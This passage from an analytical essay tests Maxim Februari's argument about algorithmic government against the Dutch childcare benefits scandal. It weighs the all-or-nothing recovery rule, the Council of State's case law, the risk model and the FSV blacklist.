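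Februari's more fundamental objection, De Vries reports, draws on a comparison with an aeroplane, in which the failure of a minor part can spread until the whole system breaks down. Dutch and European supervisors check applications one at a time and can miss their combined effect. For instance, one agency might hold back a family's benefit for a check in the same month that another recovers a debt. Each system could pass its audit while the family has nothing to live on. An auditor could look at such combinations only by examining several agencies at once. Even then, a good audit does not help someone challenge a decision unless they can find out the model's output about them.

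But Februari goes too far when he writes that the old government that was supposed to supervise digitalisation no longer exists and that something else has replaced it. The data protection authority fined the Tax Administration twice, and a court ended SyRI. Both were slow, but they still had power over the state's computer systems.

Lokin's proposal comes closest to meeting Februari's concern about hidden rules. Officials and programmers would analyse a statute in a structured way, so that anyone could trace each step in the software back to the law. If the law requires applicants to be adults, the program compares the date of birth with the date of application, and a rejected applicant can see which condition they failed. Lokin wants this work to begin while the law is being drafted. Otherwise, Lokin warns, the legislature will end up in a supporting role, putting the democratic rule of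 law at risk. This is close to Februari's own fear.

This works well for deciding who is entitled to a benefit. It is harder for choosing whom to check because, as Lokin points out, the selection criteria come from the agency's enforcement policy, not directly from the statute. The agency should ideally set them out in formal policy rules. If it also published them, a parent could see that living far from the nursery adds points and ask whether it should. The government would have to accept that some fraudsters would also read the criteria.

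Even a well-drafted rule can be unfair to some people. A parent may know exactly which article of the law led to a ruinous decision and still have no way to get it changed. The legislature has to give an official or a judge the power to make an exception, and that person has to be willing to use it.

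## How well does his account explain the benefits scandal?

Many parents in the benefits scandal could find out which rule had ruined them, but nobody was willing to make an exception. So a theory about data and secret models may not explain what happened to them.

No statement by Februari on the scandal or the FSV has turned up, though his NRC column may well contain one. His 2025 lecture does not mention the scandal, and the 2019 interview, Amnesty International's *Je moet soms flink tegen de wet aan duwen*, is about SyRI. De Vries mentions the Tax Administration's selection by nationality in her review of *Doe zelf normaal*, but there she is discussing a different book, by the former member of parliament Kees Verhoeven. The consultancy Boer & Croon wrote *Digital systems of the government not suited for data-driven working* in response to an article called "Maxim Februari on the government's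 data drift". The response blames the "Kafkaesque scenes" of the benefits affair on an urge to automate everything, but that is the consultancy's diagnosis, not Februari's.

An explanation of the scandal in Februari's spirit therefore has to be inferred from his general argument. It would be roughly that officials let a model's scores determine which parents they distrusted, and nobody could explain or correct those scores. In 2019 he said of such systems that there is "no legal protection against incorrect judgments of the algorithms".

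Other writers have explained the scandal similarly. *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire* compares the Tax Administration's self-learning model to a fish trap, because retraining on its own results made it focus increasingly on households with incomes of €20,000 or less. If that is right, it explains who came under suspicion, but not why they had to repay so much.

### The all-or-nothing rule

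A risk score only ranks applications for checking, so it cannot produce the sums demanded from parents. Van Nispen (2024), chair of that year's parliamentary inquiry, opened the presentation of its report with the words of Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who had received a letter demanding €125,000. The journalist Heikkilä describes a student with three small children who got a bill for more than €100,000 and at first thought it was a big mistake.

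The all-or-nothing rule could turn a small unpaid sum into a large debt. Suppose a nursery charges a family €12,000 for a year. The benefit covers 90 per cent, or €10,800, and the parents owe the other €1,200. They have paid €900 of their share when an official checks the file. Under the rule, parents who had not paid their whole share had no right to any benefit for that year, so the family must repay €10,800, which is 36 times the €300 they left unpaid.

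A proportional calculation would start from the €11,700 that the nursery did receive. Ninety per cent of that is €10,530, so the family would have to repay €270. The difference between €270 and €10,800 comes entirely from how officials and judges read the law, and calculating by hand would give the same figures.

The hard reading also predates the risk classification model. According to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*, half of all applicants turned out to have received too much when the Tax Administration finalised entitlements in 2008. People easily made mistakes when they applied, and the system automatically carried wrong data over from one year to the next. Computers were therefore already contributing to the problem, though not yet by profiling anyone. The first large recoveries followed, some five years before the model came into use.

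### Eight years of case law

The Council of State advises on bills, and one of its divisions is the highest administrative court for benefit cases. In 2011 that division accepted the all-or-nothing reading, which it dropped in two rulings on 23 October 2019. Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues explain in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire* that the rulings require the benefits branch to observe proportionality when it sets a benefit, reclaims it or considers reducing the claim. In the invented case, the branch would have to count the costs the family did pay, and could then still ask whether reclaiming the remaining €270 was reasonable.

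The division's president, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, defended the earlier case law after *Ongekend onrecht* had condemned it. He argued that the legislature had made the rules mandatory, which left judges no room to ask whether the outcome was proportionate. In his view, the parliamentary committee had passed over the dilemma of judges who must do justice under a harsh statute, and the division did justice in 2019 in spite of the law. In a reply to Van Ettekoven, Damen, an emeritus professor of administrative law, cites the title of an article in the newspaper Trouw that sums up this defence: the judge could have acted differently, but did not have to.

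The critics do not accept that the law left the judges no choice. Vonk (2020), a professor of social security law, writes that the division had flatly refused to weigh interests, and so gave parents no protection against years of institutional bias. Pasman (2021), in *Kafka in de rechtsstaat*, traces the affair to a "reading error", as the book's subtitle puts it.

The order of events supports the critics. The judges reached the new result in 2019 under the existing law, and the legislature then changed the law in response to their rulings. Van Ettekoven's defence is stronger for 2011 than for the later years, because a court that interprets a dry provision for the first time may not foresee what it will do to families. By 2017, when the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the branch, the judges had had six years to learn about those effects.

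### The pressure for a hard line

The public administration expert Martijn van der Steen says in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) that managers, ministers and even the House of Representatives also pushed for a tough approach to fraud, and that the general public wanted zero tolerance.

Former minister Henk Kamp's testimony to the inquiry fits badly with the idea of a state that trusts its data too much. According to a magazine column by Bouazza, Kamp testified that officials had pointed out to him that the figures showed little fraud. He chose a hard line anyway, because the figures conflicted with "the feeling" in the country. Even if ministers were credulous about what computers could find, in this case a bit more respect for numbers would have helped the parents.

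Februari's theory of the rule of law explains this better than his theory of data does. In his 2025 lecture, he insisted on separating democracy from the rule of law. He objected to commentators who think the will of the people should outweigh rules that protect the individual, and he complained that public debate is too much about influence and power and too little about careful weighing. A minister who follows the public mood against the evidence is a good example of what he feared, though it doesn't involve an algorithm.

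The 2024 inquiry found that parliament, government and the courts had all failed. According to its report, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, poor legislation laid the basis for much of the misery. Lawmakers had placed unrealistic responsibilities on people, officials treated mistakes as fraud, and politicians increased the penalties despite critical advice from the Council of State. Compulsory recovery then caused difficulties for people on benefits.

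Brenninkmeijer (2021), a former National Ombudsman, had already offered a constitutional explanation in *‘De grondbeginselen van de rechtsstaat zijn geschonden’ als ‘verschrikkelijk ongeluk’*. He thought that the legislature, the administration and the judges were too close to one another, that the system had too few counterforces, and that scholars of administrative law had failed as well.

This differs from the diagnosis of Reijer Passchier, on whom Februari draws. In Universiteit Leiden's *Legal expert Reijer Passchier on the law, Big Tech and Big Brother* (2022), Passchier warns that digitalisation gives the executive more power while parliament and the judiciary lag behind. On the all-or-nothing rule, however, parliament and the judges agreed with the executive rather than lagging behind it. Passchier's account fits the secret FSV much better.

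### What the model and the blacklist added

Imagining the same years without the risk classification model helps separate the causes. Staff would still have had to choose files to check. The rule would still have turned a gap of €300 into a debt of €10,800, and the branch would still have demanded the money at once. The CAF team would still have suspected whole groups of parents because of the nursery they used, and parents who asked what they had done wrong would still have got no answer.

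Rough figures also suggest that the model does not account for most of the victims. At about 1,200 applications a year, it would have sent staff about 8,400 from 2013 to 2019. That is about a fifth of the number of recognised victims, or at least a third if the sceptics in the NRC investigation are right. The true number of checks may have been higher, but it would have to be much higher for the model to account for most of the victims. Some victims also got into trouble before the model existed.

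The model did change who ran the risk, since being non-Dutch or poor made a check more likely. This wrongs people even if the check finds nothing. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021), the Dutch edition of its report on the scandal, the branch also stopped the payments of families the system had selected, so a parent could lose money before anyone had found a mistake. Checking families at random and stopping their payments in the same way would have hurt other families just as much, but would not have singled out foreigners and the poor.

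The model and the rule also made each other worse. An executive summary from the University of Antwerp describes an algorithm that was "extremely accurate at discovering mistakes" in a legal regime with no tolerance for any mistake. It puts the average demand at €27,500 to €30,000. An auditor who looked only at the error rate might have approved the algorithm. Greater accuracy, the remedy people usually propose for a bad model, would have made matters worse here, because the better the software was at finding missing signatures, the more families the branch would have ruined.

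The FSV blacklist did a different kind of harm. Unlike parents who received a repayment demand, people on the list had no decision to appeal against. Heikkilä reports that a listing could also raise a parent's risk score for benefits. This harm came from secret record-keeping rather than from any reading of the childcare law, and some people would have suffered it even if every repayment demand had been proportionate.

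Februari's argument fits this part of the affair best. *Profilering en de vernetwerkte overheidsinformatiehuishouding*, a study of government profiling, describes how citizens could not check whether the government had lawful grounds for processing their data, so the administrative courts could not set limits. Februari has feared this consequence since 2014. The study adds that it is avoidable. In social security cases, public bodies are usually more open about the part a risk profile has played, so the courts can intervene.

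### Judges as a safeguard

Graafland explains in his review that Februari wants companies and algorithms to be subject to legal principles such as a ban on arbitrariness and access to an independent judge. Parents in the benefits scandal had that access, but for eight years it did little for those hit by the all-or-nothing rule. The rule was not secret, and the highest court had already upheld it.

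Renske Leijten, a member of parliament, thought the effect had spread through the whole court system. According to Nationaal Archief's *Ketelaarlezing 2021* (2021), a report of a lecture on the affair, she said lower judges knew that the Council of State would not uphold a ruling in favour of parents. She called the causes a "toxic cocktail". The six-week legal limit for objecting to a decision made matters worse. Bolhuis (2021), in *Mens of computer*, points out that a citizen who misses it has next to no chance against the government, or later in court.

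A lack of interest in automation also doesn't explain the failure. In 2018 the Council of State published advice in the Staatscourant (2018), the government gazette, warning that citizens who face fully automated decisions can no longer tell which rules the government has applied. This warning closely resembles Februari's argument. In the same year, the Council's judges were still upholding a rule that anybody could read and that drove families into debt.

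Februari could answer that the judges could see from the file that a payment was missing, but not why an official had opened that file and not the neighbour's. This is true, and it is why secret selection matters. But it does not account for the all-or-nothing rule, because the judges could see that €10,800 is a lot to demand for a gap of €300 without knowing how the file was selected.

He could also point out that the rule ended when the judges reread the same law and came to a different conclusion, which is the flexibility that Hildebrandt values in natural language. But this took the judges eight years, while a programmer could have changed a line of code in an afternoon if someone with authority had asked.

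### When the law is the law

Much of the harm came from people applying written law without weighing the circumstances. *Onrecht in de rechtsbescherming*, a book on injustice in legal protection, observes that when a judge reasons that the law is the law, the individual disappears into the abstraction of the general rule. Februari makes almost word for word the same complaint about profiles, but he expects a computer to do this, and here a judge does it by applying a statute.

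The book contrasts this with a decision by the UWV, the national employee insurance agency, which had accidentally paid some people a benefit twice. It chose not to reclaim the money because repayment might hit them too hard. The author wonders whether an administrative judge would have been as generous. The contrast suggests that the choice between law and code mattered less to the parents than whether anyone was prepared to look at their situation.

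Februari can reply that the rule of law is not a sum of rules. On this view, the judges who upheld the all-or-nothing rule applied the law but neglected the weighing that the rule of law requires. He was already defending lawbreaking for the sake of the rule of law in the spring of 2019, months before the judges changed course, so he did not invent this view to deal with the scandal.

The politician Pieter Omtzigt reached a similar conclusion from the scandal itself. In *De onbetrouwbare overheid*, he admits that he dismissed many of the early signals because everything was in order on paper and he believed such things did not happen in the Netherlands. The benefits scandal and what he had seen in Malta convinced him that laws and formally independent institutions are not enough to guarantee the rule of law.

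The reply is consistent, but if judges and officials can be as mechanical as a program, then automation is only one way of losing justice, and it was not the main one in the benefits scandal. Februari can condemn what the judges did, but his theory gives no reason to expect human judges to do better next time.

More room for judgment isn't a complete answer either. In *De menselijke maat*, Brinkman and Vonk (2022) describe how strict recovery rules led to heavy debts, seizures and even the removal of children from their homes, and they see people crushed in the same way well beyond the benefits system. Yet they warn that the popular call for a return of the "human measure" also has problems. One is clear in the scandal itself, where staff used their own judgment, not a model's output, when they looked up every applicant of a particular nationality.

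In *Een dialoog met de Raad van State na de toeslagenaffaire*, Brenninkmeijer and Marseille (2021) report that parliament passed motions to guarantee that administrative judges can always test a decision for proportionality. Such a guarantee is useful when a statute forbids the test, but if the critics of the Council of State are right, its judges could have applied the test all along.
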